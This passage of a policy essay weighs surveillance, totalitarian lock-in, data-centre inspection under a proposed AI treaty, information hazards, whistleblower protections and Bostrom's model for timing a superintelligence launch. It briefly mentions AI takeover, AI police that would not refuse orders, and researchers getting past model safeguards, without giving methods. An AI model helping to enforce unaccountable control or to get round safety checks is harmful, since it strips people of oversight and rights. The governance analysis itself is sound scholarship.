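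A novel isn't evidence that this would happen, but the idea gives a useful test. If surveillance stops a share *c* of attackers, it lowers the number who succeed only if it multiplies the number who try by less than

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

A system that stopped 90% of would-be attackers would still help unless it made them ten times as common, but one that stopped 20% would do harm if it increased their number by more than 25%. The circle that Ćirković fears is therefore most likely to start when surveillance annoys many people but catches few attackers.

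### A dictatorship nobody could end

A permanent dictatorship is itself an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, and it could last even if most people hated it, as long as the few who wanted it could enforce it. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that values and institutions might become permanently locked in this century.

Past dictatorships ended when foreign armies defeated them, when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, or when a leader died and the next one loosened control. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) considers succession the key to how long a totalitarian state lasts. While free countries exist, such a state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world state would have no free neighbours, so this pressure would disappear.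 Total surveillance would make a secret revolt almost impossible to organise, and AI police wouldn't refuse to fire.

Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one.

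These figures are one economist's guesses, as he admits, but they show that a world government could raise existential risk as well as lower it. If all other existential risks together came to 0.1% a year, the total over a thousand years would be about 63%. A world government that halved the annual risk would reduce that total to about 39%, a gain of 24 percentage points. Caplan's figures imply that having one government instead of many would add about 25 points to the risk of totalitarianism, so a world government would have to reduce the other risks by more than that to make an existential catastrophe less likely. His figures may overstate the effect of merging countries, since the events that led to a single world government might themselves favour dictatorship.

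Bostrom's definition of devastation includes a pandemic that kills 15% of humanity. Risking a permanent dictatorship to prevent such a pandemic is harder to justify, because people could probably recover from the pandemic but not from the dictatorship. Accepting a 1% risk of the dictatorship to remove a 1% risk of the pandemic would save many lives on average but make an existential catastrophe more likely.

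Bostrom's best answer is that refusing to prepare could also end in dictatorship. After a terrible attack, frightened governments might rush to build a surveillance system with few safeguards, and a system designed carefully in calmer times might prevent this. That is a good reason to decide in advance which emergency powers a government may use and who can take them away, but a much weaker reason to build the surveillance system itself. Of the tests for a justified restriction, time limits and independent review would be the hardest for a worldwide surveillance system to pass, because nobody outside it would have the power to end it.

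### Thiel's warning about a world state

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, expresses the fear of a world state in religious terms. In lectures and interviews in 2025, he argued that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. In his account, people frightened of nuclear war, climate change or AI would welcome a world government that promised peace and safety, and that government would end freedom and technological progress.

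The argument doesn't depend on the theology. Caplan had made a secular version in his chapter, which he quoted on Econlib (2008). He described a "particularly scary scenario" in which exaggerated fears of doom are used to justify world government and lead to totalitarianism. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people who suffered under a world government would have nowhere else to go. Bostrom's own paper gives Thiel some support, since it accepts that one superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else would be sufficient as far as the hypothesis is concerned.

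A danger can be real even if someone could exploit the fear of it. Some dictators have used the fear of invasion to take power in countries that really did face invasion. Countries have dealt with global dangers without a world state. Under the Montreal Protocol, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and treaties have helped keep the number of states with nuclear weapons down to nine. Each treaty covers a few substances or machines and leaves governments independent in everything else.

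A world without any agreement on AI could also end up with a single ruler. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, the winner of an unrestricted race could impose the state that Thiel fears. Bostrom points out that people may also drift into surveillance without being afraid, because each new way of collecting data is convenient or profitable. Thiel's warning is a strong argument against giving one authority unlimited power to prevent disasters, but it offers little reason to oppose inspecting data centres.

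### What AI would require

The freedom tag would be badly suited to a race for superintelligence. The people to watch are in a small number of companies and governments, and cameras worn by the rest of the population would reveal nothing about what those organizations were training. If the danger is an amateur who uses AI to make a biological weapon, the police would have more reason to watch individuals. But the attacker would still need materials, so the authorities can monitor sales of synthetic DNA before they consider monitoring people's homes.

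False alarms are a far smaller problem when monitoring AI training than when monitoring people, because the most advanced training happens in enormous data centres. If 1,000 data centres were large enough to matter, a method that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise one false alarm, compared with 8 million for the world's population. Even an error rate of 5% would mean only 50 unnecessary inspections. Data centres hold private information about their customers, but inspectors can learn a lot by counting chips and measuring how long they run, without opening anyone's files.

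The treaty that MIRI drafted in November 2025 relies on this kind of monitoring. It would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip released in 2022) to be kept in a facility open to inspection, and it would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of that speed would take about five years to reach the limit. Someone who stayed below the inspection threshold would therefore find it hard to break the ban alone. But 16 H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, and many universities and ordinary businesses own more than 16, so inspectors would have to visit far more places than just the leading AI companies.

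The United States already regulates access to chips, though mainly to keep its lead over China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese companies that could not import such chips had been renting them abroad. A government can use rules like this to control large-scale computing through the businesses that sell it, without watching the public. But this rule is a poor model for a safety agreement, because it restrains only one side, and a country that has lost access to chips has little reason to let its rival's inspectors in.

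Counting chips also wouldn't catch a company that obeyed every limit on computing power but discovered a much more efficient way to train a dangerous model. Proposals to inspect whole labs would close this gap by letting outsiders examine code, see the results of experiments and question staff. Amodei's plan for independent evaluators inside each company is a mild version. Such inspections would be a heavy burden, but it would fall only on a few thousand people who chose the work. Staff at nuclear plants accept background checks and close supervision for similar reasons.

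### If training became cheap

Monitoring data centres works only while dangerous training needs a lot of computing power. If it takes 100,000 H100s today, that requirement would have to halve between 12 and 13 times before the same training could run on 16. At one halving a year, that would take nearly 13 years. If the requirement halved every 4.5 months, as often as Chan and colleagues assume software quality now doubles, it would take less than five. To keep up, inspectors would have to move from data centres to small companies, and eventually to home computers.

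Governments could delay this in less intrusive ways than searching homes. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so regulators could record each sale and limit how many one buyer may own, although chips already sold would be harder to trace. MIRI's draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient. That might gain more time than any control on chips, but the authorities would have to police what scientists study.

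If a household could one day train a dangerous AI, Bostrom's argument for watching everyone would apply to AI, and so would the objections to it. By then companies and governments would have had far more powerful systems for years, and could have used them to repair software, prepare vaccines and strengthen power grids. These defences might reduce a home-made AI to a serious criminal threat. If one such AI could still kill everyone, surveillance would have to catch practically every attacker in the world.

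A sensible aim for data-centre monitoring is therefore to gain time to build defences, without extending it to individuals by default. Legislators could set the minimum size of regulated clusters in law, so that an agency could not lower it from 16 chips to one without a public vote. They could also forbid inspectors from passing on personal data they came across for use in ordinary policing. A later parliament could repeal both limits, but it would have to do so openly.

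## Secrecy, dissent and democratic consent

An inspector who learns how a company trained a dangerous model has a good reason not to publish the method. A government might give the same reason for banning research into such methods, or for punishing someone who says the inspections are useless. But these restrictions take very different things from the public:

| Restriction | Example | What people lose |
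|---|---|---|
| Withholding dangerous technical information | Keeping secret how to make a virus more contagious | A recipe that hardly any of them need |
| Limiting research or its publication | Banning experiments that make viruses more contagious | Knowledge that might have helped to defend against the virus |
| Suppressing disagreement | Punishing a scientist who says the ban is a mistake | A way to find out whether the ban is a mistake |

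### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea, since a capable physicist who heard that fission could power a bomb might work out the rest. Even facts that anyone can look up may become more dangerous when someone draws attention to them, as Ćirković's map of possible technologies might.

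Secrecy can also backfire. An enemy who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir. Bostrom calls the book rather dull, but the attempted ban made it a bestseller. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, because people with access to secrets gain power from them. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the information does more good than harm.

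Computer security specialists have a sensible compromise between secrecy and disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, then publishes the details once the maker has repaired it or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. The same approach could work for a trick that gets an AI model to help design a pathogen. The delay protects the public while the company fixes the model, and the deadline stops the company from hiding the flaw forever.

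### Limits on research

A ban on research protects against leaks better than secrecy does, because nobody can steal results that don't exist. It also has a bigger drawback, since defenders can't learn from the research either. Knowing what to ban is also hard. Much of the physics behind the nuclear chain reaction was already public when Szilard thought of it, so a ban early enough to prevent the atomic bomb would have had to cover a great deal of physics that looked harmless.

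Bostrom points out that scholars tend to think their own field deserves support, so outsiders should help decide which research is too dangerous. Those outsiders also need reliable information. For example, under MIRI's proposed ban on research into more efficient training, inspectors would still need someone to study how quickly the amount of computation needed for training was falling. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a limit of 16 chips was still low enough.

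### Why disagreement is different

The case for withholding a recipe is that the recipe would enable people to do harm. An argument that inspecting data centres is pointless gives a terrorist nothing he can use. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard also covers only true information, so officials who silence a critic because they think she is wrong need a different justification. They are relying on their own judgement about the question in dispute.

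The best argument for silencing her is that public disagreement could weaken a policy on which everyone's survival depends. Suppose a ban on advanced AI would cut the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points if officials are right about it, but raise the risk by 2 points if they are wrong, because research would move to secret military laboratories. Open criticism would weaken the ban, so that it cut the risk by only 1.8 points if they were right. If they were wrong, criticism would bring a 60% chance of repeal before the ban did any harm. Let *c* be the probability that the officials are right. Allowing criticism is then better when

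$$1.8c - 0.8(1-c) > 2c - 2(1-c)$$

which is true whenever *c* is below six-sevenths, or about 86%. The figures are invented, but they show that officials who care only about survival still need to be very confident before silencing critics helps. They would also be silencing the people most likely to show them that they were overconfident.

Some cases are harder because the criticism includes dangerous information. A researcher who says that a company's safeguards don't work may have to explain how she got past them. She can give the details to an independent reviewer and publish only the conclusion, which is all that most people need to judge the company. Bostrom himself suggests that the strongest reason for almost unlimited free speech might be an information hazard of another kind, which is that people who allow convenient exceptions to telling the truth may lose the habit.

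### The techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wanted much more disagreement within the study of existential risk. They circulated their criticism as a preprint in 2021, when they worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, and later published it as a book chapter. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines strong longtermism with two other views:

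- **Transhumanism** holds that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human, for example as enhanced people or digital minds.
- **Total utilitarianism** can favour creating as many happy lives as possible, because each one adds to total well-being.

Cremer and Kemp point out that, under Bostrom's early definitions, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. This outcome would fall into the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

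Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share these values. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, and total utilitarians must be fewer still. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view can be true, but they object to a small and powerful group deciding which risks everyone else has to take.

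This is a strong objection to policies that depend on the value of a vast future, but a weak one to preventing extinction, because almost everyone wants to avoid being killed. Cremer and Kemp largely agree, and recommend studying how extinction could happen separately from why it would be bad.

They also complain that the field treats technology as unstoppable and so seldom asks whether to build something at all. Their example is weather modification, which the United States used as a weapon in Vietnam. A 1976 treaty banned its hostile use and seems to have curtailed research. AI is harder to restrict because it earns its makers far more money. The complaint fits the field less well than it did in 2021, now that MIRI and others openly campaign for a ban.

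Cremer and Kemp's chapter calls worldwide surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", and some readers replied online that this misread him. They are right that he doesn't recommend it for the world as it is. But Cremer and Kemp also worry about what a politician might do with his paper. Its summary for policymakers includes the advice that, in some scenarios, a surveillance system would have to exist before the dangerous technology did. An ambitious interior minister could quote that word for word. However, someone could misuse almost any warning of disaster, so this is a reason to write carefully and limit the minister's powers rather than to stop discussing the danger.

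### Pressure against publishing

In an online post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer writes that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers before its release. She says some senior scholars tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending the donors who funded their field. Much of that money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers. Cremer says she doesn't know whether the fear about funding was justified. She also says that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors.

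Several people who controlled such funds answered her publicly. One promised that the paper wouldn't count against its authors or their institutions, another said that nobody who predicted trouble had spoken for Open Philanthropy, and MacAskill offered to help fund more criticism. These replies are good evidence that the funders had not ordered anyone to suppress the paper. But when a few donors pay for most of the jobs in a field, people may keep quiet without being threatened, because misjudging how donors will react could put their jobs at risk.

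One commenter called the paper poorly argued. He said it took on too much at once, often gave a citation or two for a claim instead of defending it, and ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democracy. He added that if wrong arguments would do harm if believed, funders had a responsibility to "reduce their reach". Others objected that people should answer ideas instead of suppressing them. Someone asked whether that included directions for making untraceable poisons, and was told that those were instructions, not arguments.

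That reply is correct, so the case for secrecy about bioweapons can't justify limiting the reach of Cremer and Kemp's paper. The commenter later explained that he wanted funders to stop paying for bad arguments, not to censor them. Donors don't have to fund every critic, but if they fund only people who agree with them, they will have trouble learning when they are wrong. Cremer's remedies include a wider range of funders, money set aside for critics, and protection for whistleblowers.

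### Emergency powers

Securitisation means moving an issue from ordinary politics into national security, where governments can more easily claim emergency powers and hand control to military and intelligence officials. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) argues that scholars of existential risk have adopted this way of thinking uncritically, and that some now treat scientific research and the spread of knowledge as threats.

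Cremer and Kemp call the tendency of governments to reassert their authority in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act allowed the government to detain some migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them, and helped to create a surveillance network that lasted long after the emergency. With nuclear weapons, the United States went further and gave one person, the president, the power to launch them. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, after accounting for the size and severity of each disaster. A government with poor emergency services might rely more on these powers, so the study doesn't prove that they caused the deaths.

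In an older case, the government suspended people's rights over a threat it later admitted exaggerating. In February 1942, about ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order that let the army remove people from the west coast. The government sent about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to camps without charge or trial. The army called this a military necessity. In 1944 the Supreme Court accepted that claim and upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave. The government's lawyers didn't tell the Court that naval intelligence had advised that most Japanese Americans were loyal and that the authorities could deal with suspects individually. In 1983 a congressional commission found that military necessity had not justified the removals, and a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction. In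 1988 Congress apologised and paid each survivor $20,000.

The war was real, so officials could point to a genuine danger. The mistake was about who posed it, and the evidence that could have corrected the mistake stayed secret. Something similar could happen with AI, because the companies and a few officials hold most of the evidence about what the strongest models can do. If a government restricted people's rights because of secret tests, a judge and an independent expert would need to see the results, including any that suggested the danger was smaller than officials said.

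The case also counts against Cremer and Kemp's hope that democracy works as a fail-safe. They argue that a varied group of citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's distant prospects. That is plausible when the voters might be among the billion, but most Americans approved of removing their Japanese neighbours. Voters are much more likely to refuse burdens on themselves than burdens on an unpopular minority, so democratic consent can't replace individual rights.

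### Do long-term aims favour democracy?

Living voters may reject a policy that would protect future generations. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) see a stark conflict in such cases between the policy and legitimacy, meaning a government's right to rule. On common theories, a government has this right only if citizens consent to it, if it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens, or if it follows a fair democratic procedure.

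The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that a serious enough danger can make emergency powers legitimate, and that climate change may be a lasting danger of this kind. One could argue the same about AI. Barrett and Schmidt answer that few theorists think a state can earn the right to rule merely by doing enough good. They add that a permanent state of emergency should alarm longtermists in particular, because it could lead to a dictatorship that never ends.

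A longtermist might reply that present democracies exclude nearly everyone their decisions affect. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, they outnumber the living by more than 10,000 to one. The philosopher Ludvig Beckman argues that governments don't rule over future people, who will be able to repeal any law passed today. That works for a tax law, but nobody can repeal an extinction or a permanent dictatorship. If future people had votes, somebody now alive would have to cast them, and that person could overrule the whole electorate. An official who represents future generations is much safer if she can publish objections and delay a decision but not make it. Some places already have ombudspeople for the future.

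The practical case for democracy is also mixed. Politicians who face an election every few years have a reason to neglect a disaster that may be decades away. But Barrett and Schmidt note that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. The only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals found a strong positive correlation with democracy. This may be partly because rich countries tend to be democratic and can afford to plan ahead.

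There is also a mathematical argument, the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose an odd number *n* of voters choose between two policies, and each independently has a probability *p* of choosing the better one. The majority chooses it with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter independently has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right about 99.9% of the time. But if each voter's chance is 45%, a majority of 101 is right only 16% of the time. Barrett and Schmidt accept that questions about the far future may be too hard for ordinary voters, but say these questions may be nearly as hard for experts, which would weaken the case for leaving the decision to experts.

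The theorem also gives a reason to protect dissent, because it assumes that voters make independent mistakes. If a government lets people hear only its own opinion, they all make the same mistakes, and a vote by a million of them may be hardly more reliable than that opinion.

### Employees who warn

AI companies' own staff are often the first to see evidence of danger, and their employers can punish them for sharing it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks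 weren't illegal. After press coverage, OpenAI backed down in a dispute with one of the signatories, Kokotajlo, over his shares, but it might not have done so for someone with a less newsworthy story.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

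*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) describes a second dispute. In late September, Brockman signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Two days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside organisation investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They replied that they didn't believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

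Koch co-wrote both articles and works with AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral witness. OpenAI may have had good reasons to fire the researchers. A company must be able to fire someone who leaks security secrets, and researchers who deal with outside evaluators have many chances to share too much. But the public can't tell a real breach from a pretext if only the company sees the evidence. A regulator could examine the evidence in private, which would protect technical secrets, and require the company to show that it would have fired the researchers anyway.

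Existing law doesn't go that far. California's 2025 AI safety law protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. The law's special protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger might have to rely on the ordinary laws that had failed to cover the signatories of the 2024 letter.

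Some employees speak out despite the risk. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), and over a thousand signed the July letter about slowing development. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting one's own manager.

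### Protesters, sceptics and campaigners

Outsiders who oppose the companies have no job there to lose, but they can be arrested. In February 2025 police in San Francisco arrested members of Stop AI who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Arresting people for standing on the pavement with a sign would have been suppression of dissent, but these arrests were not if police would have treated any other blockade the same way. In September 2025 other protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind without blocking anyone's way.

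A year later, Coxon's resignation set off a campaign against the people who agreed with him. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 Twitter posts from the weeks around the resignation into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some linked AI safety to the "woke left", and others attacked METR, one of the organisations that investigated OpenAI. Every line of attack became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced many of the posts to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the White House. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

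Johnston searched for accounts that were already spreading these messages, so his results show who was loudest but not how much of the campaign was coordinated. He admits that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, and that some of the heaviest posting against them came from people with no known ties to the industry. Pinker and Marcus think most predictions of doom are wrong, and an AI company's agreement with them doesn't make their arguments worse. Calling them industry puppets would be as unfair as calling everyone who fears AI a cult member.

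Sceptics would have more to fear if people who expect catastrophe came to power. A government that believed AI would kill everyone could easily see a professor who disagreed as a danger to humanity. She would then need the same protections that a whistleblower at OpenAI needs now, including a hearing before someone she had not criticised.

Officials are entitled to their opinions, including a president who calls a risk a hoax. Using legal powers against critics is more serious, whether a government or a large company does it. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit groups that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, a watchdog that Johnston founded. OpenAI was in a legal battle with Elon Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was behind the groups. A company may need documents from outsiders to defend itself in court, but a small charity has to pay a lawyer even to contest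 such a demand, and its sources may stop writing to it if they learn that OpenAI might obtain their messages.

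## What survival policies ask of the poor, the sick and those AI already harms

The charities that OpenAI subpoenaed could go to court, but a child who needs a mosquito net, or a patient waiting for a drug that AI might help discover, has far less say over what others do in the name of survival. Émile P. Torres, an intellectual historian who used to work on existential risk, thinks longtermism gives powerful people an excuse to ignore them. In Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia*, Torres says longtermism "minimises and trivialises current-day suffering" because it expects the future to be astronomically larger than the present.

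### Two notorious passages

Many critics quote a few lines from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead argued that a good deed may do most of its good through "ripple effects". Curing a child's blindness, for example, may make the child a more productive worker, which helps other people, who help others in turn. Workers in rich countries produce more and their countries innovate more, so Beckstead thought it plausible that saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

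Beckstead explains at the start that by "important" he means only good or bad for the world in general. He sets aside justice, special obligations and how much living people should have to sacrifice. Quoted without these limits, the passage sounds like advice to let the poor die.

Other things are also far from equal. If it cost $1 million to save a life in a rich country and about $4,000 to save one with mosquito nets, the ripple effects would have to be 250 times as valuable for saving the life in the rich country to be the better use of money. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* adds that while Beckstead was writing the thesis, he gave thousands of dollars from a student income of about $20,000 a year to fight global poverty.

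The claim is doubtful even with these qualifications. Beckstead admits that nobody knows how far ripple effects reach or how good they are. If people in rich countries are more likely to invent things that help the far future, they are also more likely to invent things that endanger it.

The other passage comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks*. It lists disasters that include both world wars, the Black Death and AIDS, and says that for humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom called these disasters tragic for the people affected. He was arguing that humanity had learned to handle such dangers by trial and error, a method that can't work for extinction. In a later paper he called a disaster from which humanity recovers "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, which Torres left out, he said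 that perhaps we should view both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

The missing context shows that Bostrom was not indifferent, though a survivor of one of those disasters could still fairly object to the phrase "mere ripples". *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer versions of longtermism, such as Ord's, avoid them.

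### Ranking causes and harming people

Donors can use a ranking of priorities to decide where the next dollar would do the most good, but the ranking doesn't justify harming the people at the bottom of it. A foundation that pays for AI safety research instead of mosquito nets fails to help some children, whereas a government that seized poor farmers' land to build an underground refuge would wrong those farmers, however highly it ranked human survival.

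A harder case is a foundation that closes its HIV clinic after ten years to pay for AI research. The foundation hasn't attacked anyone, but patients have come to depend on the clinic, and the foundation owes them at least enough time to find treatment elsewhere.

Torres fears that true believers won't stop at ranking, and points to utopian movements that ended in mass killing, such as Nazism and the Taiping rebellion in 19th-century China. Anders Sandberg, a futurist who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, told Farsight that he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence. He added that any ideal can lead to terrible acts, as the search for social justice led to the Gulag. Sandberg is right that the danger isn't unique to longtermism. But a theory that places almost unlimited value on one goal needs firm limits on what people may do to reach it, and a ranking alone doesn't set those limits.

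Ranking causes can lead to deaths even when it violates nobody's rights. At $4,000 per life saved, moving $1 billion from mosquito nets to AI safety would result in about 250,000 deaths that the nets would have prevented. This might be justified if the research greatly reduced a serious risk, but anyone who recommends it should be willing to state the number of deaths. Sandberg suggests dividing effort among several causes because nobody can be sure which moral theory is right. This is sensible and would leave a good deal of money for nets.

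### The distraction argument

A separate complaint is about public attention. According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does through biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles and interviews. It attributes four effects to talk of extinction:

- Investors and the media become more excited about AI.
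- Technology executives dominate debates on policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws about future AI instead of the AI people use now.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction causes any of these. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives also dominate policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down the risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

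A few examples can't show how much more politicians would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do little to prevent an AI takeover.

The argument returned in September 2026, when Altman, Amodei and Musk called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres was growing and schools were starting to ban AI from classrooms. Her argument doesn't depend on whether the executives are sincere.

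Three days later, Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, attacked a "cult of AI" whose members think they have a moral duty to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, using whatever resources it takes. This is a good objection to people who want to race, but a weak one to people who want to slow down. Lennard's examples, the campaigns against data centres and classroom AI, also count against her argument, because they grew during three years in which warnings of extinction were often in the news.

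### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

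The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded that people can discuss distant dangers without neglecting current ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. But a few headlines in a survey can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, and public concern isn't the same as funding or law. Someone can worry about both bias and extinction, but a legislative committee with time for one AI bill this year has to choose. A $10 million grant to study AI takeovers can't also pay for lawyers to help people wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm. The experiments didn't track budgets, bills and court cases over several years, which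 researchers would have to do to find out whether warnings of extinction deprive these people of help.

People who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and don't see what extinction has to do with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more effectively. Coxon's resignation, ten months after the paper came out, showed that a warning of extinction can reach an enormous audience, but not that the audience will stay interested.

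### The people who would die waiting

The sick have a different objection to slowing down advanced AI, which is that they might die of diseases it could have cured. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the more common comparison to Russian roulette.

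He considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

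These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, the model often recommends waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for people who care only about how long they can expect to live:

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
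| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The waits are short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. They also end while the danger is still high. In this model, the risk at the best moment to stop waiting is

$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

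where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400) and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. Someone who followed the model would wait 9.4 years and then accept nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom also tries more cautious assumptions, in which each extra year of life counts for less than the one before, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. These assumptions lengthen many of the waits. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

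The best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal. A government that gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favor an earlier launch too. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries.

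### Objections to hurrying for their sake

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, the mathematician who defended Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, calls this attitude abhorrent. He objects that the paper he is criticizing doesn't address consent. He thinks a solid majority of people should have to agree, though not everyone on Earth. He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects most people would reject even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

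Häggström's other objection is that the model leaves out future generations, although many living people care about them. This matters a great deal, because Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which did count future people, put safety far ahead of speed. Bostrom acknowledges that the new paper excludes them and that it doesn't by itself support any policy.

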